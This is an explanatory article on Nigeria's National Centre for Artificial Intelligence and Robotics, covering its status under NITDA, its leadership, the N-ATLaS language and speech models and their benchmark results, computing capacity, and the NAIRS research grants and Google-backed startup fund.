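# Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR)

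## What the centre is and who runs it

The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) is a Nigerian government centre in Abuja, the capital. It promotes research on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and related technologies, and their practical use. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), a federal agency, built the centre and opened it on 13 November 2020. Since then the centre has trained people, supported startups, helped write Nigeria's National AI Strategy and put its name to N-ATLaS, a set of language and speech models for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. It did much of this work with NITDA, the ministry that oversees NITDA, and private partners.

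### From the Ministry to NITDA to the centre

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (the Ministry) supervises NITDA, which runs the centre. NITDA's powers come from the National Assembly's *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007). Under that Act, the President appoints NITDA's Director-General and can remove them on the minister's recommendation. The Director-General handles daily administration, and a governing board has overall control of the agency. The minister may give NITDA general policy directives, which it must follow. Each year NITDA must also send the minister its spending estimates by 30 September and a report with audited accounts by 30 June. The Act gives the minister no role in the daily running of a unit like the centre, so formally the Ministry's instructions reach the centre through NITDA.

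The Act defines "the Minister" as the one responsible for science and technology. The communications ministry has since taken over that role, and ITEdgeNews described it as supervising NITDA in August 2022. In June 2026 the ministry's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, visited the agency, and the two sides promised to coordinate better on technology policy, according to Business Hallmark's *NITDA, ministry deepen partnership to drive Nigeria's digital economy*.

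### A centre without a law of its own

The 2007 Act does not mention the centre, which was created thirteen years later. NCAIR cites no other statute when it describes itself. It calls itself one of NITDA's "special purpose vehicles", NITDA's term for a unit it sets up for one task. In company law the phrase usually means a separate legal entity, but neither the centre nor NITDA's *National Center for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* mentions incorporation. ITEdgeNews has called the centre a "subsidiary", but it was probably using the word loosely.

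The centre also appears to have originated in an administrative decision. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), the August draft from the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, traces the centre to the first version of NITDA's own Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan. The draft says the centre's work is in line with the National Digital Economy Policy and Strategy for 2020–2030, which it says had already listed AI as one of eight pillars. The Ministry also counts the centre among its own initiatives, which is fair only in the sense that it supervises NITDA, the agency that built the centre.

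So the centre most probably operates under NITDA's general powers, which the NITDA Act makes broad enough to cover it. The Act requires NITDA to determine which areas of information technology need research and to facilitate that research. It also allows NITDA's board to divide the agency into as many departments as the board sees fit.

If the board can create a unit like the centre, it can presumably merge, rename or close it without going back to the National Assembly. The centre has outlasted the government that opened it, but no law obliged the next government to keep it. Only an Act that named the centre would protect it if NITDA changed its mind. ITPulse's *12 points to note in nitda act 2017 when enacted* (2021) reported that NITDA was seeking a new Act in August 2021 to replace the 2007 one.

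The Act makes NITDA a body corporate that can sue and be sued in its own name. A unit inside NITDA has no such standing, so the centre's contracts would be NITDA's. People who work at the centre as public employees would also be NITDA staff. The agency appoints its staff with the board's approval, and the board sets their terms of service.

The centre's money would also come through its parent, NITDA. NITDA keeps an account for federal allocations, grants, gifts and fees, and the Act also set up a National Information Technology Development Fund. As enacted in 2007, the Act financed the fund through a levy of one percent of the pre-tax profits of telecoms, internet, pension, banking and insurance companies with a turnover of at least 100 million naira. NITDA may spend the fund on salaries, property and anything else connected with its functions, so it can finance the centre without a separate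 vote in the National Assembly.

The centre's own description gives no budget or headcount, and neither does NITDA's description of it. *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives no figures either. A national contact point supplied the entry, and most of its wording matches NITDA's, so it is hardly an independent check. Any official figure would most likely be in NITDA's estimates and audited accounts.

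### Promoting AI and regulating it

NCAIR gives its mission as promoting the "research, development, and adoption of AI, robotics, and 4IR technologies". 4IR stands for "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for the current wave of digital technology. The centre's stated aims are economic growth, a better quality of life and global competitiveness, and its longer description adds entrepreneurship and jobs. It can encourage these by funding, teaching, building and advising, but companies are not legally required to follow its advice.

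A regulator has a different job. It licenses people to sell products or offer services, checks whether they follow the rules, and penalises those who do not. The OECD entry marks the centre as "non-binding".

NCAIR's parent, NITDA, does have binding powers. On a sponsored newspaper page, NITDA describes its role as developing, regulating and advising on information technology. Under the 2007 Act, failing to comply with NITDA's guidelines and standards is an offence. Where no other penalty applies, a first conviction can bring a fine of 200,000 naira, a year in prison, or both, and later convictions can bring 500,000 naira, three years, or both. NITDA has to work with the Standards Organisation of Nigeria, the national standards body, on enforcement. *NITDA's new framework and the future of Nigeria's digital ecosystem* (Agaka, 2026) discusses a recent example of NITDA's regulatory work, a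 framework with standards for software design, secure coding, testing and certification before deployment.

Because NCAIR is part of NITDA, the people who write standards can easily consult the people who build the technology. But it would be awkward for NITDA to regulate AI when one of its own units exists to promote it.

### What officials promised in 2020

Isa Ali Pantami, then minister of communications and digital economy, opened the centre, as Viewpoint Nigeria reported. Technology Times credits him with leading the project under President Muhammadu Buhari and quotes his description of the centre as "the first of its kind in Africa". PRNigeria's *NITDA Establishes National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotic NCAIR* (2020) gives the fullest account of the speeches. Viewpoint Nigeria's report repeats it almost word for word, so the two are effectively one source.

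Pantami promised a leading hub for innovation, research and development, knowledge transfer and training. NITDA's Director-General, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, argued that AI could add 5 to 15 percent to a developing country's GDP, which for Nigeria, with a GDP of about 400 billion dollars, would mean 20 to 60 billion dollars in ten years. PRNigeria gives no source for the percentages. The estimate covers AI in the whole economy, and Abdullahi did not say how much of it the centre would bring about, so it can't be used to judge the centre's results.

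Pantami also said that adopting regulatory sandboxes would help the centre speed up the growth of the digital economy. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a new product on a limited scale, often with some rules relaxed, and watches what happens before deciding how to treat the product in general. In PRNigeria's report, he named no sector, start date or body to run the trials. The lack of a named body matters because the centre has no rules of its own to relax, so NITDA or another regulator would have had to take part.

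There is little sign that a sandbox followed at the centre. None is mentioned in NCAIR's account of its work, NITDA's description or the OECD entry. This is weak evidence, since a small trial could have ended without being mentioned on a web page, but a government centre would probably advertise a working sandbox.

### The Wuye building and its workshop

The centre shares a building complex at No. 790 Cadastral Zone in Wuye, a district of Abuja, with the Office for Nigerian Digital Innovation. In 2020 PRNigeria listed a digital innovation lab, a "makerspace" and fabrication lab, facilities for printed circuit boards, a 3D printer, a co-working space for startups and training rooms. The centre relies on the cloud of Galaxy Backbone, a government-owned network company, for computing power.

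NITDA and NCAIR give different lists of the centre's intended research areas. NITDA lists six: machine and deep learning, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections), blockchain, intelligent robotics, extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), and digital manufacturing and prototyping. NCAIR's own page lists fourteen, with "Finance AI" appearing twice. It includes machine learning, robotics, blockchain and the Internet of Things but omits extended reality and manufacturing. It adds language processing, computer vision, data science and drones, along with AI for health, agriculture, education, finance, trade and security. NCAIR's list therefore focuses much more on AI and the sectors that might use it. Fourteen areas is a lot for any research centre, so the list is better read as a statement of interests than as a set of running programmes.

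NITDA says the centre also collaborates with universities and other agencies, does consultancy and develops products. In November 2021 ITEdgeNews reported that NITDA was working with the army, through the centre, to produce digital tools for gathering intelligence.

The fabrication lab, or FabLab, is a workshop where computer-controlled machines turn digital designs into physical objects, so entrepreneurs can make prototypes without owning a factory. Its starting date is unclear. NCAIR says the centre and the FabLab both opened on 13 November 2020, but ITEdgeNews reported on 20 May 2022 that NITDA had launched the FabLab through the centre.

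Both dates can be right. PRNigeria's report from the day of the opening lists the fabrication lab and the 3D printer, so the workshop existed in some form in 2020. The 2022 event was most likely its opening to outside users, or a relaunch with more equipment. Officials sometimes open a facility well before anyone can use it, and the pandemic would have made a delay more likely. On this reading, NCAIR's 2020 date marks a ceremony and does not show that anyone was making prototypes in Wuye before May 2022.

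### The people in charge

Bosun Tijani and Abdullahi held the two posts above the centre in late 2026. Tijani was minister on 3 November, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported his remarks to the Oxford Global Think Tank. Abdullahi was still NITDA's Director-General on 25 November, when *NITDA calls for local technology development to strengthen AI trust* (Alimi, 2026) reported a message that a colleague had delivered on his behalf.

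Abdullahi has therefore been in office for as long as the centre has existed. The 2007 Act limits a Director-General to two four-year terms, and since he already held the post in November 2020, he would have to leave by November 2028 at the latest. His successor will matter a good deal because the centre depends on its parent agency's support.

Olubunmi (Bunmi) Ajala, a data scientist and economist who used to lecture at Coventry University in England, heads the centre. His projects include an algorithm for finding AI researchers of Nigerian descent, whom the Ministry set out in 2023 to recruit for its AI strategy. NCAIR lists him as a member of the international team working on a "State of the Science" report on AI safety.

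Sources differ on Ajala's title. He signed as National Coordinator in *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators* (Aiyegbusi and Ajala, 2024), a Google blog post announcing a startup fund. He had the same title in an October 2025 interview, Vanguard's *Nigeria on track in emerging tech development* (2025). NCAIR's website lists him as National Director, as does ICEGOV's *Olubunmi Ajala*, a profile from a conference series on electronic government. Neither page is dated, so the title may have changed after the interview, or both may have been in use at the same time. The missing dates also make the evidence that he held the post in late 2026 weaker than the evidence that Tijani and Abdullahi held theirs. Reports of the 2020 opening quote the minister and the Director-General but don't name a head of the centre, so they don't show who led it before Ajala.

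According to ICEGOV, Ajala, the centre's head, is also the minister's technical adviser on AI, research and data. That role gives him direct access to the Ministry, although the Director-General and the board formally sit between them. This probably helps the centre, but it also makes credit for national AI projects harder to assign, because Ajala may be working on them for the centre, the minister or both.

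## The N-ATLaS language models and the computing behind them

N-ATLaS stands for "Nigeria – Automatic Transcription and Language Systems". It consists of one text model and four speech recognisers. The text model answers written questions and translates, and it handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and English. The recognisers turn recorded speech into text and cover the same three Nigerian languages and Nigerian-accented English. N-ATLaS is the centre's best-known technical product, although Awarri, a private technology company in Lagos, appears to have done most of the engineering.

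### From the announcement to the release

The government announced the project in April 2024, according to TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages*. Another TechCabal article, *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*, dates the government's partnership with Awarri to September 2024. Both dates can be right if the government announced the project before settling the partnership.

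Bosun Tijani, the minister, presented the models in New York on 21 September 2025, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The models went onto Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A sample answer on the text model's card, the page that documents it, is dated 11 June 2025, so a working version had existed for at least three months before the presentation. In that sample, the model's instructions give its name as "AwaGPT".

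### Recordings, translations and fine-tuning

Awarri started by building LangEasy, a platform where people record their voices. Thousands of Nigerians contributed samples in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Nigerian Pidgin, with help from 3MTT, the Ministry's digital skills programme. The recordings were then cleaned, transcribed and annotated.

For the text model, Awarri adapted Llama-3 8B, which the American company Meta had released for others to build on. "8B" means eight billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Awarri fine-tuned Llama on examples that pair a request with a good answer. The model card, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, gives the size of this training data as 391,956,264 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one place and "over 400 million" in another. It lists about 318,000 examples in English and about 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and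 Yoruba, so examples averaged roughly 430 tokens.

Much of this text probably began in English. Awarri collected open datasets, translated material with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, and generated more examples from Nigerian web sources such as BBC Pidgin and Punch. People checked and corrected the translations. Awarri doesn't say how much came from each source, but three equal totals suggest that it translated a common set into each language. If so, N-ATLaS was trained partly on Yoruba produced by the foreign systems its builders offer an alternative to, including any mistakes the checkers missed.

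Awarri may also have started from a slightly later model than the card's label suggests. The card lists a maximum of 131,072 token positions, which matches Meta's Llama 3.1, while the original Llama 3 had a maximum of 8,192. The difference matters for the comparisons with plain Llama below.

The speech recognisers are fine-tuned versions of Whisper Small, an OpenAI model with 244 million parameters that processes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. NCAIR's *Igbo ASR*, the model card for the Igbo recogniser, lists LangEasy recordings and public datasets as training data. It also gives a "training time" of 120 hours, which probably refers to computing time rather than the amount of Igbo speech used.

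### Who built it

TVC News credited NCAIR and partners, including Awarri, with building N-ATLaS. The documents published with the models suggest a smaller role for the centre. The suggested citation for the text model lists Awarri and NITDA as authors, and users of the models must credit Awarri and the Ministry. NCAIR appears in the acknowledgements and in a governance clause, under which the Ministry leads oversight of the models "in collaboration with" the centre. Awarri is the "technical maintainer and custodian".

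TechCabal's two articles fit this division. They quote Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, on how the company collected data and built the models, and neither mentions NCAIR. The centre does publish the models on its Hugging Face account.

Most likely, the Ministry started the project and mobilised the 3MTT volunteers, Awarri did the engineering, and NCAIR published the result and helps oversee it. NCAIR staff may also have done technical work, but none of these documents credits them with any specific part of it. TechCabal describes the funding details as opaque, so it is unclear what the government paid.

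### Is it open source?

Tijani calls N-ATLaS open source, but Awarri Technologies restricts who can use it and for what purpose. Neither restriction is allowed under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which most developers follow. Anyone can download the text model after logging in to Hugging Face and agreeing to share their contact information. Subject to those restrictions, they can then run it, change it and pass it on without paying.

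An organisation, institution or project needs a commercial licence from Awarri and the Ministry if it has more than 1,000 active end-users, meaning people who directly interact with the output within a rolling 30-day period. The terms make no exception for charities or schools, although TechCabal described the limit as one on commercial products. A free homework app with 1,200 pupils a month, for example, would need the licence.

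The terms also forbid surveillance, disinformation, and military or intelligence use. Intelligence tools like those NITDA was developing with the army in 2021 could not use N-ATLaS without separate permission. Modified versions must keep the same terms, and renamed versions must carry the words "Powered by Awarri".

"Open-weight" is a better label, because people can download the model's weights but the card doesn't include the training data. There is a reasonable case for the restrictions, because researchers pay nothing, large users help to fund the work, and the bans target obvious harms. But the restrictions make the licence much narrower than Apache 2.0 and MIT, the permissive licences that Awarri cites as its inspiration.

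Some press coverage made stronger claims than the minister. *Nigeria Launches N-ATLAS V1* (Amonimo, 2025) called the model "fully open-source" and built "from scratch", though it also mentions Llama and the 1,000-user limit. The article also said that N-ATLaS copes seamlessly with speakers who mix languages, but the terms of use list "limited handling of code-switching" among the model's known weaknesses.

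### How good is the text model?

Awarri's own evidence consists of human ratings, which averaged 4.21 out of 5 for English, 3.98 for Hausa, 3.87 for Igbo and 2.69 for Yoruba. The number of evaluations ranged from 1,662 in English to 140 in Hausa.

Hausa got a perfect 5.00 for usefulness and 1.11 for "bias/fairness", but the card has no explanation of whether a low number means little bias or little fairness. The six scores listed for Yoruba average about 3.0, well above the published 2.69. Without the questions or the raters' instructions, nobody else can repeat the evaluation.

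Ajayi (2025), in *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?*, compared N-ATLaS with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B. The test is repeatable and uses a smaller version of *AfroBench*, a benchmark by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues that tests language models on 64 African languages. The prompts contained no worked examples. Each cell in the table below gives Llama's score first and N-ATLaS's second. The translation rows use chrF, which measures the overlap of short runs of characters with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

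| Task | English | Yoruba | Igbo | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a user's intent | 70.3 → 62.6 | 13.6 → 25.8 | 18.6 → 28.7 | 18.2 → 39.2 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 74.1 → 82.9 | 23.7 → 64.9 | 37.2 → 69.1 | 41.5 → 71.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 45.9 → 49.7 | 36.6 → 39.4 | 37.8 → 39.6 | 37.8 → 41.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 30.8 → 68.4 | 22.9 → 35.8 | 23.0 → 36.5 | 23.2 → 43.7 |
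| General knowledge | 41.0 → 52.0 | 29.3 → 33.5 | 28.5 → 33.7 | 27.6 → 34.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 66.5 → 60.9 | 20.0 → 31.2 | 21.0 → 24.6 | 25.1 → 34.2 |
| Translation from English | – | 12.3 → 27.2 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 26.0 → 49.6 |
| Translation into English | – | 22.9 → 38.9 | 26.6 → 45.4 | 31.2 → 51.0 |
| Average without translation | 54.8 → 62.8 | 24.4 → 38.4 | 27.7 → 38.7 | 28.9 → 44.1 |

N-ATLaS beat Llama on every task in all three Nigerian languages. When Ajayi put five or seven worked examples in the prompt, N-ATLaS's averages rose to 47.9 in Yoruba, 49.3 in Igbo and 54.6 in Hausa, while Llama's fell slightly.

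Some of the gap may come from how Llama was tested. With five examples, Llama's accuracy at identifying intents in English fell from 70.3 to 5.0 percent. Ajayi rejected a fault in the set-up as the explanation because N-ATLaS improved under the same conditions, but fine-tuning might simply have made N-ATLaS better at handling a prompt format that Llama handles badly. Llama's 30.8 percent for English reading comprehension may also reflect the prompt format, since it is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and a model that solves two thirds of English word problems can presumably understand an English paragraph. If Awarri did start from Llama 3.1, some of the gap also reflects Meta's progress rather than Awarri's.

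The translation scores are better evidence because Ajayi also published the models' output. When translating a short quotation into Yoruba and Hausa, Llama kept repeating a phrase, while N-ATLaS produced coherent sentences that kept the main message.

One mathematics problem shows both the gain and its limits. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so he covers 540 metres a week. In Yoruba, N-ATLaS answered 540, while Llama replied in English and wrote "whatever that means" after words in the question. In Igbo, N-ATLaS answered 1,260, as if he ran the three sprints every day. Ajayi counts its Hausa answer of 180 as another mistake, but the Hausa question as printed contains only one "3", which makes 180 correct.

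Newer general models do much better than N-ATLaS on at least one kind of question. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, in five languages. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
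| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS (8B) | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 (8B) | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a small model to Nigerian languages doesn't supply it with Nigerian facts. Their table supports this, but it also shows that N-ATLaS did as well as Qwen3 and better than Mistral Large 3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters as N-ATLaS. N-ATLaS averaged 9.2 percent across the four Nigerian languages. With 100 questions per language, differences of a few points could be chance.

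The test is also narrow. A single survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so the test mainly measures whether a model has learned the contents of official tables. It didn't include Llama without the fine-tuning, so it can't show what the fine-tuning added.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) gives some idea of the Igbo ability N-ATLaS started from, though it did not test N-ATLaS itself. Human judges scored models' answers about Igbo culture out of 8. With prompts in Igbo, a Llama 3 8B model scored 0.00 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.44. Any usable Igbo from an 8-billion-parameter Llama is therefore an achievement, but Igbo speakers already had a general model that did far better than plain Llama.

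### How good are the speech recognisers?

Speech recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The model card for NCAIR's Igbo recogniser does not report a word error rate. Awarri told TechCabal that its models were "achieving over 80% accuracy across supported languages". If that refers to words, the error rate is below 20 percent, but the article does not name a test set.

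Outside researchers have tried two of the recognisers. In *From Speech to Text Corpora*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) ran the Hausa recogniser on about 20 hours of YouTube audio, including news, music and entertainment. Native speakers rated 50 random segments on a scale of 0 to 100. The mean rating was 57.4, and 60 percent of the segments reached the pass mark of 60. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. The test produced no word error rate because there were no correct transcripts to compare with.

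News from BBC Hausa and Voice of America gave better results than music. Adjovi and colleagues judged the output good enough, after modest correction, for building text collections. They had often seen ordinary Whisper mistake Hausa songs and religious content for Arabic, and they found that this output avoided the problem.

Yoruba proverbs were harder to recognise. Abolade (2026), in *ÒWE-Voice*, recorded six hours of them and tested NCAIR's Yoruba recogniser alongside MMS, a multilingual speech model. The tests measured errors in words and in tones, which distinguish otherwise identical Yoruba words. Abolade concluded that current systems don't capture the language's cultural nuances. Proverbs use unusual language, so the results are weaker evidence of how the systems handle everyday speech.

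Large general speech recognisers also have trouble with everyday Yoruba. According to *WaxalNet* (2026), Whisper-Large-v3 struggles badly with Yoruba spelling and sometimes replaces slang with an English word that sounds similar. MMS handles tone marks better but fails on conversation and on loan words such as "komputa". This leaves room for a good local recogniser, but only a test on the same recordings could show whether NCAIR's is better.

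### Doubts, downloads and later versions

At the launch, TechCabal warned that N-ATLaS could become "a symbolic achievement rather than a catalyst". Ordinary Nigerians had no app to use, and developers who wanted to build one faced expensive computing, scarce data and little funding. Afariogun replied that the first release was for developers, who would build products on it. He also argued that Nigeria would fall further behind if it waited for its own data centres before making software.

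Others asked why Nigeria needed its own model. Afariogun told TechCabal that foreign companies don't prioritise Nigerians, and that ChatGPT attempts Yoruba "but not as a Nigerian would". The NaijaFacts scores weaken this argument on factual accuracy, but they don't test his point about whether a model's Yoruba sounds natural.

One early user was Lena, a Lagos education company. Its co-founder, Bilesanmi Faruk, had connected the Yoruba and Nigerian English recognisers to a microphone for live translation, and was building them into an offline app for children. He spoke of reaching "the next 100 million learners". Lena would pass the free limit very early in that growth.

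Use of the text model looks modest. In August 2026 its Hugging Face page showed 259 downloads in the previous month and 18 "Spaces", small web applications hosted on the site. No commercial service listed there ran the model for customers, though 19 people had asked for one. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one developer can serve many people and copies can circulate elsewhere, but a widely used model would normally have far more.

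The page still showed version 1.0 from September 2025. Awarri Technologies plans more languages, support for longer texts and further training on human feedback. Awarri also told TechCabal in 2025 that it had released a Pidgin model, which isn't among the five listed in the terms of use.

The main successor so far is ATLAS Umoja AI, a partnership through which Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo will share data and expertise on African languages. GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' association, announced it in July 2026. Tijani presented it as growing out of N-ATLaS. The founding partners include the Ministry and Awarri, but not NCAIR.

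### Could the centre have trained it?

NCAIR lists its computing capacity as 100 virtual processors, 100 GB of memory and 100 TB of storage, all on Galaxy Backbone's cloud. A virtual processor is a share of an ordinary computer chip. The list includes no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training because they carry out thousands of calculations at once.

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each one. Two bytes hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, the correction that training calculates for it. Four more hold a precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages that the standard training method, Adam, uses to smooth the corrections. For Llama-3 8B:

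8 billion parameters × 16 bytes = 128 GB

That already exceeds the centre's 100 GB, before counting activations, the intermediate results that a model stores while it processes text.

Awarri used an 8-bit version of Adam, which saves memory by shrinking the two averages from eight bytes per parameter to two. That leaves about 10 bytes per parameter, or 80 GB, which would fit with a little room to spare. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs even less memory because it freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters. The frozen model takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the added parameters amount to 1 percent of its size, they need about 1.3 GB more. Awarri describes its method only as "supervised fine-tuning", which could mean either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

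Speed is the bigger obstacle. A common rule of thumb for full training is six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 392 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over two days. The same pass would take about seven months if the centre's 100 virtual processors managed a combined 10¹² operations a second, which is only a plausible guess.

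Awarri therefore almost certainly trained the text model elsewhere. Afariogun told TechCabal that the company relies on Amazon's and Google's cloud services because Nigeria lacks data centres that can support large-scale AI training. He didn't explicitly say that N-ATLaS was trained on those services, but they are the most likely place. Officials had shown interest in providing computing power, and the National AI Strategy includes infrastructure goals.

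The centre's allocation is more useful for smaller jobs. Its memory could hold the finished text model, which needs about 16 GB, and Afolabi and colleagues ran N-ATLaS on a single 24 GB GPU. The model would run slowly on ordinary processors. Fine-tuning a Whisper Small recogniser needs only about 4 GB before activations, by the same 16-byte rule, so the centre could at least experiment with the speech models on its own allocation.

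## Research grants, training and support for startups

The centre's other work is research grants, money for startups, a contest and training, most of which it shares with NITDA and the Ministry. Only the Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme (NAIRS) has produced results that outsiders can check, as published papers. For the AI Fund with Google and the Hack4Livestock contest, officials have announced how many entrants they chose but not what those entrants did afterwards. For most of the training, the only figures available, if any, are for attendance.

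### The NAIRS research grants

The Ministry launched NAIRS and NITDA paid for it. The centre's formal role in the scheme is unclear. The official call for applications, NITDA's *Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme*, doesn't mention the centre, but its head, Ajala, has spoken to the press on the scheme's behalf.

Applications opened on 13 October 2023 and closed on 15 November. NITDA wanted groups that brought companies and researchers together, and each group had to be able to publish at least one peer-reviewed article within a year of receiving the grant. A panel of AI experts judged the proposals on originality, feasibility, fit with the Ministry's priorities and the applicants' track record. The panel had 25 members according to Techpoint Africa, but 26 according to the minister, as quoted in Voice of Nigeria's *NAIR scheme*. More than 4,000 researchers applied, according to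 TechCabal's *Nigeria jumps from zero to 20 AI compute research papers*, and the Ministry announced 45 winners in December 2023.

The full list, in Condia's *Nigeria awards AI research grant to Lendsqr and 44 other startups*, has 15 projects in health, 11 in agriculture, five each in education and sustainability, and three each in finance, in governance, and in utilities and intellectual property. They include a wearable sensor for detecting lung cancer, drones that find and spray crop pests, software that recognises offensive posts in Nigerian languages, and a project to protect dancers' intellectual property. Thirty of the winners are listed as researchers, 12 as startups and three as technology companies, although some headlines called them "45 startups".

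NITDA offered each winner up to 5 million naira, or up to 225 million in all, but the government probably paid out less. In September 2024 Tijani said that NAIRS and a second scheme, for farming technology, had together awarded 200 million naira to 55 recipients, as Akintaro reported in *Tech schemes* (2024). On those figures, the average NAIRS grant would be 4.4 million naira if the ten startups in the farming scheme received nothing, and 2.2 million if each received the maximum of 10 million. However, Tijani may have been rounding, or counting only the money paid by then.

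By August 2025 the grantees had published 20 peer-reviewed papers, two of them in Springer journals, according to TechCabal. That is a fair return on grants worth at most about $3,400 each, but the scheme required each of its 45 grantees to publish an article within a year, which would have produced at least 45. Peer review is slow, so some papers were probably still to come. Neither TechCabal nor NCAIR lists the 20 papers, so it is hard to say how many grantees had published. It was probably fewer than 20, because one team working on tomato disease published two papers in 2025.

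Techpression's *Nigeria awards 45 AI researchers and startups with ₦5 million grants* said that NAIRS would run for three years with a new call each year. There is no sign of a second round, and NCAIR still put the number of grantees at 45 in April 2026.

### Were there really no papers before?

TechCabal reported that Nigeria had gone "from zero to 20" papers in 18 months. NCAIR (2026) repeats the claim in *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, Ajala's edited compilation of AI activity across the country. Ajala told TechCabal that officials had found thousands of AI papers by Nigerians, "but none tied to Nigerian institutions".

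His claim conflicts with the Ministry's own figures. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an August 2023 white paper by the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, counted 1,349 AI publications by authors at institutions in Nigeria. The Ministry took them from Lens, a database of scholarly work, as the first step in its search for AI researchers of Nigerian descent. Ajala built the algorithm for that search, so he was in a good position to know the figure.

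The "zero" makes sense only as the number of papers NAIRS had produced before it gave out any grants. The 20 papers are the scheme's output and don't show how much Nigerian AI research has grown.

The paper counts in NCAIR's compilation are also hard to reconcile. It reports more than 28 Nigerian papers at top AI conferences, but the appendix it cites for details lists 15. Two are from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, three are from a conference called ICAIR, and ten are from AfricaNLP, a workshop on African languages. The appendix does not include the tomato papers.

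### What one grant produced

The tomato project is the easiest to examine because its data and methods are public. *Tuta absoluta* is a moth whose larvae tunnel into tomato plants, and Nigerians call the damage "tomato Ebola". For *YOLO for early detection and management of Tuta absoluta-induced tomato leaf diseases* (2025), Shehu, Ackley and colleagues photographed leaves on three farms in Yobe State, in the north-east. They chose 326 images, and experts drew boxes around the healthy and infected leaves. The team then used a laptop to train YOLOv8, an existing model that finds objects in pictures, to draw such boxes automatically.

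The team measured mean average precision, a score out of 1 that rises as a model finds more of the right objects and raises fewer false alarms. The model scored 0.737 and 0.733 on two of the farms and 0.614 on the third, and it beat three other models on every farm.

In the main test, the model missed 20 of 38 infected leaves, a weakness its scores don't show. It found 10 of 18 on the first farm, 5 of 9 on the second and 3 of 11 on the third. A farmer who relied on it to catch an outbreak early would overlook about half of the infected leaves. The true rate could be much better or worse, because there were so few test images. Shehu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and call for more images. They found no earlier study that had tested such methods on Nigerian tomatoes, so the public dataset may be more useful than the model.

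TechCabal described several NAIRS projects as "already tested in the field". For the tomato model, this means the pictures came from real farms. The paper doesn't describe farmers using the model or saving crops with it. TechCabal's other example is a system that adjusts traffic lights to the flow of cars instead of changing them every 60 seconds. No project on the 2023 list matches that description, though one on managing "urban resources" might have developed into this system.

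Ajala said that the government created NAIRS so that Nigerians at home and abroad could produce "Nigeria-led" research. The tomato team only partly fits that aim, because its lead author works at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand and only two of the paper's five institutions, the University of Calabar and a company in Port Harcourt, are in Nigeria. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy still chose the project to open a series of online lectures it organised with NITDA and Lagos Business School. Tijani said he hoped such projects would grow into startups, according to the Ministry's *Nigerian Researchers Present AI-Enabled Solution to Tomato Ebola Disease*.

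### The AI Fund with Google

NCAIR and Google launched the AI Fund in September 2024, and NCAIR took applications through its website. The fund offered 100 million naira to ten startups, along with Google's AI tools, mentoring from its engineers and up to $3.5 million in Google Cloud credits. Neither partner has said who provided the 100 million naira.

NCAIR's *AI Fund in Collaboration with Google* required applicants to have a headquarters in Nigeria, at least one Nigerian founder, a live AI product and "compatibility with Google products". It gives an application period of 10 to 25 September but doesn't say who judged the applications or how many there were. The six-week virtual programme ran in October and November.

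The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Ministry, Google Collaborate to Support AI-Powered Startups in Nigeria* (2024) named the winners:

| Startup | What it uses AI for |
|---|---|
| BetaLife Health | Predicting demand for blood and matching blood types |
| Bunce | Personalising companies' messages to customers |
| CDIAL AI | Turning speech into text and text into speech in 13 languages |
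| Farmspeak | Detecting disease and controlling climate for livestock farmers |
| Lendsqr | Running loan operations |
| ProDevs | Matching African technology workers with employers |
| Rana Energy | Managing power supply for underserved users |
| SaaSPro Health | Helping doctors with medical records |
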